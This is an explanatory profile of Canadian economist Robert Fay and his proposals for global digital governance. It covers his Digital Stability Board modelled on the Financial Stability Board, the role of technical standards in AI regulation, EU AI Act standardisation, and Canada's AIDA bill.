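# Robert Fay on global digital governance and international AI standards

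## Who is Robert Fay, and why does he think the data economy needs global rules?

Robert (Bob) Fay is a Canadian economist who writes about how governments should regulate data, artificial intelligence and digital platforms (the search engines, social networks and online marketplaces that connect users and collect data about them). He worked for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which studies and coordinates economic policy for mostly wealthy countries, then for Canada's central bank, and then for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. His best-known proposal is the Digital Stability Board, an international body for data, AI and platforms modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries.

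Most of Fay's writing on the subject dates from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and its rivals appeared. He had Google, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon in mind, and by "AI" he mostly meant the machine-learning systems that turn data about people into predictions, rankings and targeted advertisements.

### Career

Fay was born in Toronto, has a master's degree in economics from Queen's University and spent ten years in Paris as an OECD economist, according to his Bank of Canada biography. The Bank hired him in 2001 as a principal researcher and made him a director the next year, responsible for structural questions about the Canadian economy and for short-term forecasts. In 2010 he became special assistant and chief of staff to the governor, Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025. From September 2013 Fay was deputy head of the Bank's international department, where his subjects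 included the international monetary system and the global financial architecture. He also led work at the Bank on what digital technologies meant for Canada's economy, according to a biography from Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme.

Fay bases his case for a digital counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, on the board's public record rather than on his own time at the central bank. He does draw on his years in government when he discusses how departments work together. At a May 2021 panel on the attention economy, which appeared in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2022), he said that digital technologies affect every portfolio while governments work vertically, ministry by ministry. In his experience, cooperation between departments becomes very difficult once their priorities compete.

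By late 2019 he was at CIGI, which gets its funding from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. He was first director of global economy and then, by October 2020, managing director of digital economy. He still held that post in 2023, according to the credits of CIGI's *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?* (2023). The author note on an article of 26 November 2024 lists him as a senior fellow, so he probably changed roles between those two dates, though websites sometimes update author notes after publication.

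### How data turn into market power

Fay's economic argument begins with a trade that most people make without noticing. He told the Canada School of Public Service panel that internet users barter their personal data for services. While a web page loads, Google auctions the visitor's attention to advertisers, along with what it knows about that visitor. The more advertisers know, the more the advertisement is likely to be worth to them. These auctions happen billions of times a day. When Fay looked through his Google privacy settings, he found about 200 companies tracking him, none of which he had heard of.

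The data then move along what Fay (2020) called the data value chain in *The role of international policymaking and cooperation in promoting a more inclusive digital economy*, a speech to a United Nations expert group. Machine-learning algorithms turn bulk raw data into information and knowledge, which people or firms then act on. For many users, the last link is a social media platform. Fay sees pooled data as a kind of public good, from which societies can draw new insights and make better decisions, and he pointed to data projects already running in developing countries. But he objects that a few firms control the data and that the benefits go outside those countries.

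A few firms dominate the data economy largely because of scale. Suppose a company spends $100 million to build a prediction system and almost nothing to serve each extra user. The cost per user falls from $10 with ten million users to $1 with a hundred million. There is also an economy of scale peculiar to data, since more users generate more data, which make the predictions better. Dan Ciuriak, a CIGI senior fellow and former deputy chief economist at Canada's foreign ministry, set this out in a 2020 talk that he and Fay gave together, published in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2021). He also described economies of scope, in which different kinds of data gain value when a firm can check them against each other. In his example, Facebook wanted its users' financial information because it would make everything else it knew about them more useful.

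A company that gets there first therefore has a lead that grows by itself. In *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance*, Fay (2024) also lists network effects (a service is worth more to each user when others use it) and information asymmetries (the firm knows far more about the market than its customers or regulators do).

The other half of Fay's argument concerns intellectual property. Data, software, patents and copyrights are intangible assets, meaning they have no physical form, and an economy that draws most of its value from them is an intangible economy. Many people can use a piece of software at once, so its owner earns money by controlling who may use it and charging for access, and economists call this income rent. In *Towards the Digital Stability Board for a digital Bretton Woods*, an interview with The Science of Where Magazine during the pandemic, Fay said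 that firms in this economy still compete fiercely, but to control intellectual property and its rents rather than by cutting prices for consumers. He called the outcome a "winner-takes-most" structure. Ciuriak compared Canada's position to that of a Monopoly player who goes round the board, collects $200 at Go and pays rent to the people who own the squares.

Ciuriak presented the numbers behind this in the joint talk. Intangible assets made up 17% of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1975 and 91% in 2019. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook were together worth about $4 trillion but had roughly $225 billion of tangible assets. Canada invested about 2.6% of its GDP in intangibles in 2017, less than half the American rate of around 5.5%.

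These figures support part of the claim. Estimates of this kind usually count as "intangible" whatever is left of a company's market value after subtracting tangible assets such as buildings and machines. That remainder includes brands, staff know-how and investors' hopes about future profits, so it doesn't measure how much of the value comes from data, let alone from market power. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia who sat on the 2021 panel with Fay, questioned an earlier step in the argument. Companies insist that advertising aimed at individuals works very well, she said, but some academic studies find it not much more effective than other kinds. If those studies are right, the personal data that Fay regards as the source of the platforms' lead is worth less than advertisers pay for it, though the platforms would still have the advantages of scale and network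 effects.

### What he has written on productivity, jobs and AI

Fay has published little on the economic effects of AI itself, but his research at the central bank dealt with related questions. The papers on his Bank of Canada page include a long review of research on Canadian productivity and a study of slack in the American labour market, which pointed to the high shares of involuntary part-time workers and long-term unemployed. Others examine why business investment stayed weak for years after the 2008 financial crisis. One of these attributes the weakness in advanced economies after 2014 mainly to falling commodity prices and rising uncertainty, and predicts that population aging will hold investment back in future. This conventional macroeconomic explanation is very different from his later emphasis on data and intellectual property.

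The Bank's early work on digital technology was cautious too. In *Digitalization and inflation*, a staff note that Fay did not write, Charbonneau and colleagues (2017) reviewed existing research and judged that digitalization might raise market concentration. They reasoned that it should also raise productivity, but the gain had yet to appear in the statistics. Their review reflects the evidence in 2017 and does not cover the AI systems of the past few years.

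Fay's most concrete example on AI and work comes from around 2000, when he worked at the OECD on statistical models meant to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early enough for governments to help them. American law barred such models from using age, gender or race, but he told the 2021 panel that it was easy to find permitted variables, such as educational attainment, that correlated with the forbidden ones. Much of the current argument about biased algorithms concerns the same problem, and Fay's point was that policymakers had known about it for twenty years without solving it. The example is about fairness in prediction and doesn't show how many jobs AI creates or removes.

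Fay returns to economics in his 2024 article, where he writes that there is no agreed method for valuing data because their value depends on how they are used and on the rules that govern that use. He sees some promise in markets and mentions the local exchanges in China where firms trade datasets for AI. More recent CIGI work addresses the same problem. Ciuriak's *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* starts from the view that data are the essential capital asset of the modern economy. Neither Fay's article nor Ciuriak's premise provides an estimate of how much AI adds to output or how it affects wages.

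### Five divides

Fay thinks digital technology splits societies in several ways, including through concentrated markets. In the interview with The Science of Where Magazine, he named five "technological divides" and took most of his examples from the pandemic.

The access divide separates people with good broadband and affordable devices from those without, when lockdowns had made both nearly indispensable. The knowledge divide is about understanding what a technology does and the consequences of using it. Fay's example was COVID-19 exposure-tracing apps. Citizens and governments were still arguing about their effectiveness, privacy and security after they were released. Fay uses "trust divide" to mean the difficulty of telling accurate information from false, which bad actors exploit. He cited bogus cures and ransomware attacks.

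The other two follow directly from the economics. Market power was evident in 2020, when the share prices of large technology multinationals rose sharply while smaller firms serving domestic markets, including some innovative ones, went bankrupt. The distribution divide concerns who gets the proceeds. Fay pointed to the OECD talks on sharing tax revenue from multinational digital firms. After the United States withdrew from the talks, Canada, France and Britain proposed to act on their own. He also included the dispute over sharing vaccine patents in this divide.

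The list is a useful summary of grievances, but the case for international action is stronger for some items than for others. A national government can lay broadband or teach digital skills on its own, but it needs agreement from other countries to settle where a multinational pays tax.

### Three data realms, and everyone else

The international part of Fay's argument is about who writes the rules. He divides the digital world into three "data realms", a term from a 2018 article by the trade scholars Susan Aaronson and Patrick Leblond. The slides for his 2020 speech say the United States focuses on the market, Europe on the citizen and China on the state.

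| Realm | How the rules work, in Fay's account of 2020–21 | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Trade agreements keep data flowing freely across borders; safe-harbour clauses shield platforms from liability for users' content; platforms largely set and enforce their own terms | American platforms, to which the data return |
| European Union | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and other rules aim to curb platforms' market power | Individuals, through legal rights; the EU has no champions of its own |
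| China | A national firewall and a requirement to keep data inside the country, with a massive database of citizens | The state and the national champions it builds |

In the policy brief *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021), Fay and Rohinton Medhora, then president of CIGI, argue that many countries must choose a realm to follow and have little or no influence over its decisions. Fay's standard example is the GDPR. A Canadian firm that wants to do business in Europe with personal data has to comply, so the regulation becomes a de facto standard in Canada, even though Canada had no part in drafting it. Fay thinks the regulation has many good features, but he objects to how it became the rule for everyone.

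In the 2020 speech, he said roughly 2 billion people lived inside the three realms and close to 6 billion outside. These figures are roughly right. China had about 1.41 billion people that year, the EU about 450 million and the United States about 330 million, or 2.2 billion together. That left 5.6 billion of the world's 7.8 billion people outside.

The totals are harder to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the people "inside" live in China, where citizens have little say over how the state uses their data, and Fay describes in his slides a lack of voice inside the realms as well as outside. Some outsiders do have power, including India, with well over a billion people, and Japan, which used its 2019 presidency of the G20 (the forum of major advanced and emerging economies) to put "data free flow with trust" on the agenda. The complaint about lacking a voice best fits small and poor countries,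 along with mid-sized ones like Canada whose firms depend on foreign markets.

Fay gives several reasons why countries cannot fix this individually. He told the 2021 panel that competition cases take years and that the damage is done before the courts finish. Economists favour open data flows because pooled data bring social benefits, but the same flows add to the monopoly power of US-based companies, and nobody has settled who should make that trade-off. He also fears a digital version of tax havens, with firms moving to wherever privacy law is weakest. In *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, a 2019 opinion article in The Irish Times, he argued that the benefits are greatest when everyone can take part in one global internet economy instead of several separate ones.

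The tax-haven comparison is in tension with Fay's complaint about the GDPR. If foreign firms must follow Europe's rules to reach European customers, then a strict rule has spread beyond Europe, and firms can't escape it by moving to a lax jurisdiction. Both points can still be true, because the GDPR protects people in Europe and leaves a Kenyan's or a Canadian's data to other laws. But Fay gives no example of a data haven, so he supports that part of his argument only by analogy.

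He is also encouraged that the platforms themselves have asked for common rules, because one regime would cost them less to comply with than many. On the 2021 panel, Tworek advised scepticism when companies lobby for a particular kind of regulation, since it may lock in the firms that already dominate. Her warning matters more for Fay than for most reformers, because he set out to address entrenched incumbents.

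Fay has become somewhat less confident in a global answer. In October 2020 he told the United Nations group that the Digital Stability Board offered "a way forward". In November 2024 he wrote that new international institutions "may be required", but that this was "highly challenging" in the current global context.

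## What is the Digital Stability Board, and how would it work?

The Digital Stability Board (DSB) would be a permanent international body where governments, regulators, standard setters, civil society groups and technology companies work out common rules for data, AI and digital platforms. Nobody has created it. Fay first proposed it in 2019 and described it most fully in a September 2021 policy brief with Rohinton Medhora. The board could not make law. Like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), it would depend on its members to carry out their agreements at home.

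### What Fay takes from the banking crisis

Fay's comparison starts in the 1990s, when some banks and insurers were becoming very large global companies under light regulation. Fay and Medhora recall that many people saw the financial system as a global public good, which brought new services to new customers. Policymakers trusted self-interest and concern for reputation to restrain the banks. Financial products were so opaque that their wider risks were hard to see, and the 2008 financial crisis followed.

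An international body for spotting such risks, the Financial Stability Forum, had existed since 1999. Fay and Medhora call it a "talk shop". Its membership was limited, and no country had to act on its recommendations. In April 2009 the G20 re-established it as the FSB, with a broader mandate to promote the reform of financial regulation. The FSB had a chairperson, a steering committee, a full-time secretary general and a larger secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

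The FSB's plenary, where all the members have representatives, takes the main decisions. It had 73 seats when Fay described it in an essay for CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019). Of these, 59 belonged to 25 jurisdictions, six to four international financial institutions and eight to six bodies of standard setters, regulators and central banks. The FSB assesses where the financial system is vulnerable, develops policies to deal with the weaknesses and then monitors whether countries carry them out. Working groups handle each stage and can include people from countries outside the FSB.

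None of this rests on a treaty. G20 leaders set the FSB's overall objectives, and the FSB reports back to the G20. The arrangement still operates. Bailey (2026) wrote the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* before their October meeting in Bangkok. G20 members also make requests of the FSB. While it chaired the G20, South Africa commissioned a review of how the FSB monitors implementation, which Bailey mentioned in November 2025.

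Fay thinks the big platforms today resemble the banks before 2008. They operate across borders, write their own codes of conduct and reveal little about how they work, while governments hardly discuss the risks together. He and Medhora call them "systemic operators with little oversight". In 2019 Fay wrote that misuse of the platforms' data could make the damage from the financial crisis "pale in comparison". He gave no estimate to support this, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. The simpler case for coordination is that the companies operate globally while regulators' authority stops at the border.

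### Plenary, working groups and G20

In the 2021 brief, the DSB's plenary would meet once a year, perhaps more often while members were setting it up. It would choose priorities, oversee the work and decide what concrete outcomes the board should achieve. Working groups with clear mandates would do the detailed drafting and report to the plenary, which would report to the G20. Standard-setting bodies, governments, regulators, civil society and the platforms would join the plenary's discussions and make up the working groups. Fay and Medhora also imagine an authoritative annual publication on digital opportunities and risks, similar to the reports of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

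They leave open who would vote and what would happen if members disagreed. In 2019 Fay said that the plenary would consist of officials from the countries that joined, which suggests that companies could speak but not decide. Even so, a company that helps draft a rule about its own product has considerable influence over it. Fay's funding plan from the same year could increase that influence. Member countries would pay, alongside voluntary donations and in-kind contributions from working group participants. Large platforms can spare expert staff much more easily than a consumer group or a small country can, so without limits on in-kind contributions they might do much of the drafting.

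### The five tasks

The board would mainly coordinate standards, regulations, principles and policies along the data value chain. The subjects include privacy, ethics, data quality, algorithmic accountability, social media content, competition policy, the integrity of elections, and interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together. A Digital Standards Working Group could start the work. Countries would share a set of principles and adapt them to their own values and customs. This makes agreement easier but limits what an agreement can achieve. The United States, the European Union and China differ sharply on privacy and online speech, so a principle that all three accept may be too vague to change what any of them does.

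The board would also monitor whether countries carried out the principles, standards and policies. It could do much of this by contributing to the OECD's peer reviews, the country assessments of the IMF and the World Bank, and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) work on digital trade. In a peer review, the members of an organisation examine how well one of them has kept to commitments they all share. Fay and Medhora also want peer reviews of the social media platforms, to see how they meet the rules, but they don't say who a platform's peers would be. If other platforms did the reviewing, a company such as Google would be judging a competitor. A review by governments would be closer to an inspection, and a company that had never agreed to it could refuse.

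A third task, assessing risks, would probably meet the most resistance. Because the digital economy changes quickly and regulation changes it further, the board would examine both new technologies and the intended and unintended effects of the rules. It would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms to do this. Fay and Medhora expect the platforms to fight this, but they argue that it is no different in principle from the access that regulators of banks and medicines already have. In practice, though, national laws oblige banks and drug companies to hand over information. A board without a treaty would have to rely on companies that volunteered it, or on national regulators that had the power to demand it and the legal freedom to share it.

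In the brief, the board would also try out new forms of governance, a task that was not among Fay's four objectives in 2019. Its main tool would be the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Financial regulators use sandboxes widely. Fay and Medhora would use them to assess the risks of a new regulation and to let more people take part in designing it.

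Finally, the board would pass its work to other organisations and to national governments, particularly those with few specialists. In 2019, Fay gave the example of the WTO, whose trade rules he thought needed updating for big data and AI. This might be the most useful of the five tasks for a small country, which could adopt a tested rule instead of writing its own.

### An illustration: auditing recommendation algorithms

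The example here is invented because Fay doesn't follow a single rule through the whole process, but its steps come from the 2021 brief. It concerns recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees next.

Suppose the plenary decides that large platforms should pay independent auditors to check these algorithms every year. It sets a two-year deadline and gives a working group the mandate to draft a rule. The board has real authority here because it controls its own agenda.

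The working group includes regulators from six countries, a standards body, academic researchers, a children's charity and two platforms. It has to decide what counts as "large" (say, 50 million users), what the auditors test for (say, whether the algorithm steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm) and who sees the results. The platforms want the audits kept confidential and the charity wants them published, so they compromise on a public summary and a full report for the regulator. The plenary approves the draft and sends it to the G20, whose leaders endorse it. Their endorsement gives the rule political weight, though it is still only a recommendation.

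Each government then decides what to do with the rule. Country A passes a law with fines for platforms that skip the audit. Country B puts the rule into a voluntary code, which three of its five large platforms sign. Country C does nothing, because its biggest platform has lobbied against the rule. The board can offer Country C advice and a model law, but it can't force the country to adopt the rule.

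Two years later, peer reviewers publish a report that praises Country A, notes the gaps in Country B and criticises Country C. They also ask the platforms for their audits. In Country A, the regulator already has the audits and may be able to share them. In Country C, the company declines, and the reviewers can only say so publicly.

In the last step, the board's analysts compare the audits they did receive. They find that the algorithms now recommend fewer self-harm videos, but that teenagers are sharing the same videos in private group chats, which the rule doesn't cover. The analysts report this to the plenary, which can give a working group a new mandate. Any resulting rule will again need governments to adopt it.

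The DSB would have almost as little power to compel countries as the Financial Stability Forum, which Fay and Medhora criticise because no country had to follow its recommendations. The Forum's successor, the FSB, also lacks treaty powers, but in 2009 the G20 gave it a mandate from national leaders, a stronger organisation and regular reporting on who had done what. The DSB's influence would have to come from the same sources.

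### From Dublin to the G20

Fay wrote the first version of his proposal with the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy in mind, a self-selected group of parliamentarians who wanted to regulate platforms. Owen, Docquir and colleagues published the collection containing his essay on 29 October 2019, shortly before the committee met in Dublin. Fay called the committee a "natural springboard" for the board because its 11 countries varied in size, culture and institutions. Together they had more than 400 million people, about 5% of the world's population. In The Irish Times he wrote that "global leaders" should give the board its mandate and that any country or organisation could join, at the start or later. The board would begin by listing the work already under way elsewhere and looking for gaps.

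The committee had a weakness as a starting point. Parliamentarians can hold hearings and change the law at home, but they don't usually speak for their governments, whereas government leaders gave the FSB its authority.

Owen and Medhora's (2020) April essay for Project Syndicate, *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*, called for an effort on the scale of the 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, where the Allies planned the IMF and the World Bank. The essay begins by noting that governments' extraordinary measures against COVID-19 had made the unthinkable possible. Fay had mentioned the conference's 75th anniversary in 2019, and he now went further. In his interview with The Science of Where Magazine, he called for a "Bretton Woods-style agreement" that would result in the DSB.

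The IMF and the World Bank rest on treaties and can attach conditions to their loans, while the FSB has no treaty and no money to lend. Fay uses Bretton Woods to convey the size of the task and the FSB to explain how the new body would work, so the board's power would follow the FSB model.

In October 2020 Fay presented the board to a United Nations expert group on the digital economy and put much more stress on poorer countries. The board would represent civil society and developing countries through its structure and an outreach programme. In his slides, he promised an "explicit role for developing countries" and described the Grand Committee as a "coalition of the willing". By then politicians from 19 countries had taken part in its meetings, including Argentina, Morocco, Singapore and St. Lucia. Fay said these countries included the American, European and Chinese data realms and went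 beyond them. But his list includes neither China nor India, the two most populous countries in the world, so a board that grew out of the committee would have started without them.

The 2021 brief drops the committee and asks the G20 to create the board. Fay and Medhora argue that the G20 had done this before with the FSB, and that the G20 existed to bring more voices into global discussions and was already working on data flows, trustworthy AI and digital taxation. They may also have chosen the G20 because they were writing for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises it. The brief cites Fay's chapter "A Model for Global Governance of Platforms" on how the board would leave room for national values and cultures. The chapter appeared in *Regulating Big Tech* (2021), edited by Martin Moore and Damian Tambini.

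The G20 includes China, India, the United States and the EU, which solves the problem of the missing powers. But most developing countries, which Fay had spoken up for a year earlier, have no seat of their own. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States, the EU or China could each block a body that Fay intended partly as a check on their dominance.

Fay responded by looking for a sponsor among the G20's other members. In an interview with Gateway House, an Indian think tank, he said that India could use its coming presidency to "champion" the people outside the data realms. He pointed out that India was the world's largest democracy, had the largest digital identity programme and was working hard on data governance. An article for ORF, another Indian think tank, made the same appeal and repeated the four mandates of 2019 almost word for word. Both texts refer to the Global Partnership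 on AI, which began in June 2020, and to India's presidency as upcoming, so either may be older than the 2021 brief.

The order of G20 presidencies favoured Fay's approach. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the group in turn from 2022 to 2025, which RSIS (2025) describes as four years of leadership by the global South. The four countries did a lot of digital work. Policy Innovation Lab's *Synthesising G20 messages on AI, DPI and digital transformation* draws on more than 200 official G20 documents and finds three connected priorities: digital transformation, AI and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). None of the four presidencies created the DSB. The United States took over in December 2025. The first of its themes was prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens", according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance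 Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026).

The idea found support outside CIGI. In a 2022 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*, former WTO head Pascal Lamy and Bruno Liebhaberg recommended that the G20 establish a Digital Stability Board that would report to it. Government officials, regulators, companies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations would sit on the board. They would monitor business practices, technology and regulation, and set out policy priorities and options. This board would have a more modest role than the one Fay and Medhora describe, and governments would accept it more easily because it would mostly monitor and advise.

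### How much of the proposal is about AI?

AI is part of every version, but platforms and personal data get most of the attention.

| Version | Main concern | What it includes on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 essay | Platforms, disinformation and privacy | Rules along the "data and AI value chain"; eventually, a universal declaration on AI ethics modelled on the one on human rights |
| October 2020 speech | Developing countries' lack of influence over data rules | A passing reference to the benefits of AI; the mandates mention only the "data value chain" |
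| September 2021 brief | Platforms as "systemic operators" | AI in the board's remit, beside big data and platforms; standards for algorithms on bias, explainability, safety and risk |
| Gateway House interview | Countries outside the data realms | A question about regulating AI, which Fay answers mostly in terms of data |

The interview shows fairly well how Fay thought about AI at the time. When Gateway House asked how India and Canada could build a framework for regulating it, he talked about consent agreements that nobody has time to read, control over data, data portability, privacy and social media platforms. This focus made sense when the AI most people encountered chose their advertisements and news. If a system's main danger is how it uses personal data, rules on data address much of the problem.

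They cover less of it for today's general-purpose models, which can write software or help find security flaws without using anyone's personal information. The brief's standards on safety and risk and its demand for access to algorithms could extend to such models. But Fay and Medhora wrote the brief for platforms already in use, and they don't discuss testing powerful models before release.

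## What part do technical standards play in his plan, and what would it mean for Canada's AI rules?

Fay wants the Digital Stability Board to begin with technical standards, which are agreed specifications for how a product, process or system should work. Most are voluntary. Fay and Medhora argue that law usually lags behind technology, and that standards and soft law (principles, codes and guidelines without legal force) can fill the gap. Governments later write many of these standards into regulations, and treaties refer to them.

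CSA Group, a private standards organisation, writes the Canadian Electrical Code, and the provinces adopt it as law, often with changes. Under a WTO agreement, members must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that helps write a standard can therefore influence the law in places where it has no vote. This is a large part of the appeal for Fay, who objects that Canada had no part in drafting Europe's privacy regulation.

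Michel Girard, a CIGI fellow who used to work at the Standards Council of Canada, adds a political reason in CIGI's 2019 collection on platforms. He wrote that growing nationalism was weakening treaty-based organisations, but countries could still cooperate on standards because nobody had to adopt them. That may be too hopeful, since Fay and Medhora themselves say China is determined to become a leading standard setter so that it can embed its technology and spread its values.

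### From a list of subjects to a working standard

Fay and Medhora list subjects that need standards at each stage of the data value chain. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Stage | Subjects they list | A question that a standard could answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Control and ownership, portability, sharing, removal, tracking, cybersecurity, encryption and anonymisation, access, use, quality, storage | In what format must a social network hand over a user's data when she leaves? |
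| Algorithms | Ethical use and bias, tagging, explainability, interoperability, safety, risk | What must a bank tell someone whose loan its algorithm refuses? |
| Platforms | Content dissemination, competition, privacy, interoperability, transparency | Which figures must a video site publish about the posts it promotes? |

Some of these subjects suit standards better than others. Engineers can agree on a file format for moving data and test whether it works. Competition is harder, because a standard can make two services compatible, but someone still has to decide whether one company should be allowed to buy the other.

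Explainability lies somewhere in between. Fay and Medhora name it without describing a standard, so this example uses the invented bank from the table. The standard must first specify who the explanation is for, since a rejected applicant wants a reason she can act on, while a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves. If the explanation is for the applicant, the standard could require the bank to tell her within ten days the main reasons for the refusal and one change that would have led to approval, such as an income $4,000 higher.

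The standard then needs a test. An auditor could take 200 refusals in which the bank said a higher income would have led to approval, raise each applicant's income by the stated amount, and run the algorithm again. If the standard requires 95% accuracy, the algorithm must now approve at least 190 of the 200. The auditor could also show the letters to people with no training in finance and ask them what the applicant should do.

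The bank might run these tests itself or pay an independent certification body to do so. Girard favours independent certification and writes that standards bodies draft their documents so that another party can test against them. National accreditation bodies are responsible for checking the certifiers.

A bank could pass this test and still treat people unfairly. If it refused everyone from a poor neighbourhood and told them that was why, its explanations would be accurate. The test also requires an algorithm with a separate input for income. A large language model that reads a whole application as text may give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its decision, so a standard for such models would need a different test.

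### Many standards bodies and one working group

Fay and Medhora name four organisations already working on standards. The first is Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. It writes information technology standards, including some for big data, privacy and AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Girard mentions its "7000 series" of standards and an ethics certification programme. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, holds an annual meeting of regulators and was working on facial recognition standards in 2021. The fourth, OCEANIS, is a forum where organisations discuss standards for autonomous systems.

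Fay complains that nobody coordinates this work. In 2019 he added that many existing initiatives have narrow mandates, which may not represent wider interests.

Girard's essay cites a survey that found more than 200 organisations setting standards for digital industries, and an estimate that about 60% of information technology standards came from consortia. Consortia are groups, mostly of companies, that formed because the traditional standards bodies were too slow. They produced many specifications, including those for USB drives and Blu-ray discs. Girard objects that neither consortia nor open-source software projects are set up to ask the public what it wants. By the time a project begins, its founders have already decided whether to build the product and why, and the participants work on how to build it.

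The board would have a Digital Standards Working Group to write standards that different countries could share, covering both the technology and the governance of data value chains. Fay and Medhora take the idea from a 2020 paper by Girard. He points out that the growth of the internet led to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules that let networks exchange data, and argues that the digital economy now needs its own body, with working groups and permanent funding.

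The comparison is imperfect because internet engineers mostly wanted the same thing and could see whether a message arrived, while governments and companies negotiating a privacy standard may want opposite results.

It is also unclear how many standards the working group would write itself. Fay says he doesn't want to reinvent existing work, but a group that sets its own standards could become one more organisation on a list of 200. The working group would probably be most useful if it kept track of who was doing what, asked existing bodies to resolve conflicts and drafted standards only where nobody else had.

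### Who decides what counts as technical?

The main objection to relying on standards is that large firms and rich countries dominate the committees, which then settle moral and political choices as if they were engineering questions. In the loan example, someone had to pick 95% rather than 80%, and someone decided to test whether the explanations were accurate but not whether the refusals were fair. Twenty specialists on a standards committee might settle such questions in an afternoon, without the open debate they would get in a parliament.

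ISO gives each member country one vote, but the experts who draft the text are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. This favours large technology companies, which can send people to a dozen committees, over consumer groups, which may struggle to send someone to one. Richer countries have the same advantage over poorer ones.

The process can also be hard to follow from outside. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has called for more transparency in the drafting of Europe's AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Outsiders can't judge how much influence companies have if they can't see who argued for what, though her request doesn't establish that companies control the outcome.

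Fay's reply is the board's multi-stakeholder design, which would put civil society groups and governments from outside the data realms in the working groups with the companies. This would improve on an industry consortium, but less clearly on ISO, because Girard says international standards bodies already follow six WTO principles, including openness, consensus and help for developing countries to take part. If those principles haven't produced equal influence, more seats probably won't either. The board would have to pay for the time of people who can't afford to attend.

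His allowance for national differences may be a better answer. An international standard could specify how to test the bank's explanations and let each parliament set the passing score. Banks would need only one testing method, and elected politicians would make the most obvious value choice. The method would still involve some judgements, such as which refusals the auditor samples.

### AI standards in 2026

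In December 2023, after Fay made his proposal, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an AI management system. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, but it doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

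Europe has gone further by connecting standards to a law. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act leaves the details to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint committee on AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

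The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but Europe wanted its own version because the international standard helps organisations pursue their own objectives responsibly, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Fay hopes to avoid this kind of duplication, though here it reflects a difference in purpose.

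Much of the rest is unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 documents from the joint committee as published and 35 in development. The published documents include technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. The standards on risk management and on how AI systems should keep logs are still drafts. The logging standard went out for comment in May 2026. That step had been due in February 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, and publication is forecast for May 2027.

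The two organisations have tried to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft can skip the formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The organisations then leave comments from the consultation for the next version of the standard. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the consultation stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Even so, if a charity spots a problem, companies may adopt the first version before anyone deals with it.

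The EU has also given companies more time. It amended the Act in 2026, and the law will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the standards weren't ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought Brussels time.

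Fay was right that standards would become part of AI regulation. But in Europe the law came first and then had to wait for the standards, the reverse of the order he describes. Standards can fill a gap in the law only if they are finished before there is a law, and a worldwide working group would probably be even slower because it would have to reconcile more countries with less in common.

### AIDA and Canadian policy since

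Canada tried to legislate early, with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which went to Parliament in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, monitor their systems and publish plain descriptions of them. Scassa (2023) notes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the act also covered the use of anonymized data in AI. A minister would have enforced the law with help from a new commissioner, and the largest companies would have faced fines proportional to their global revenue.

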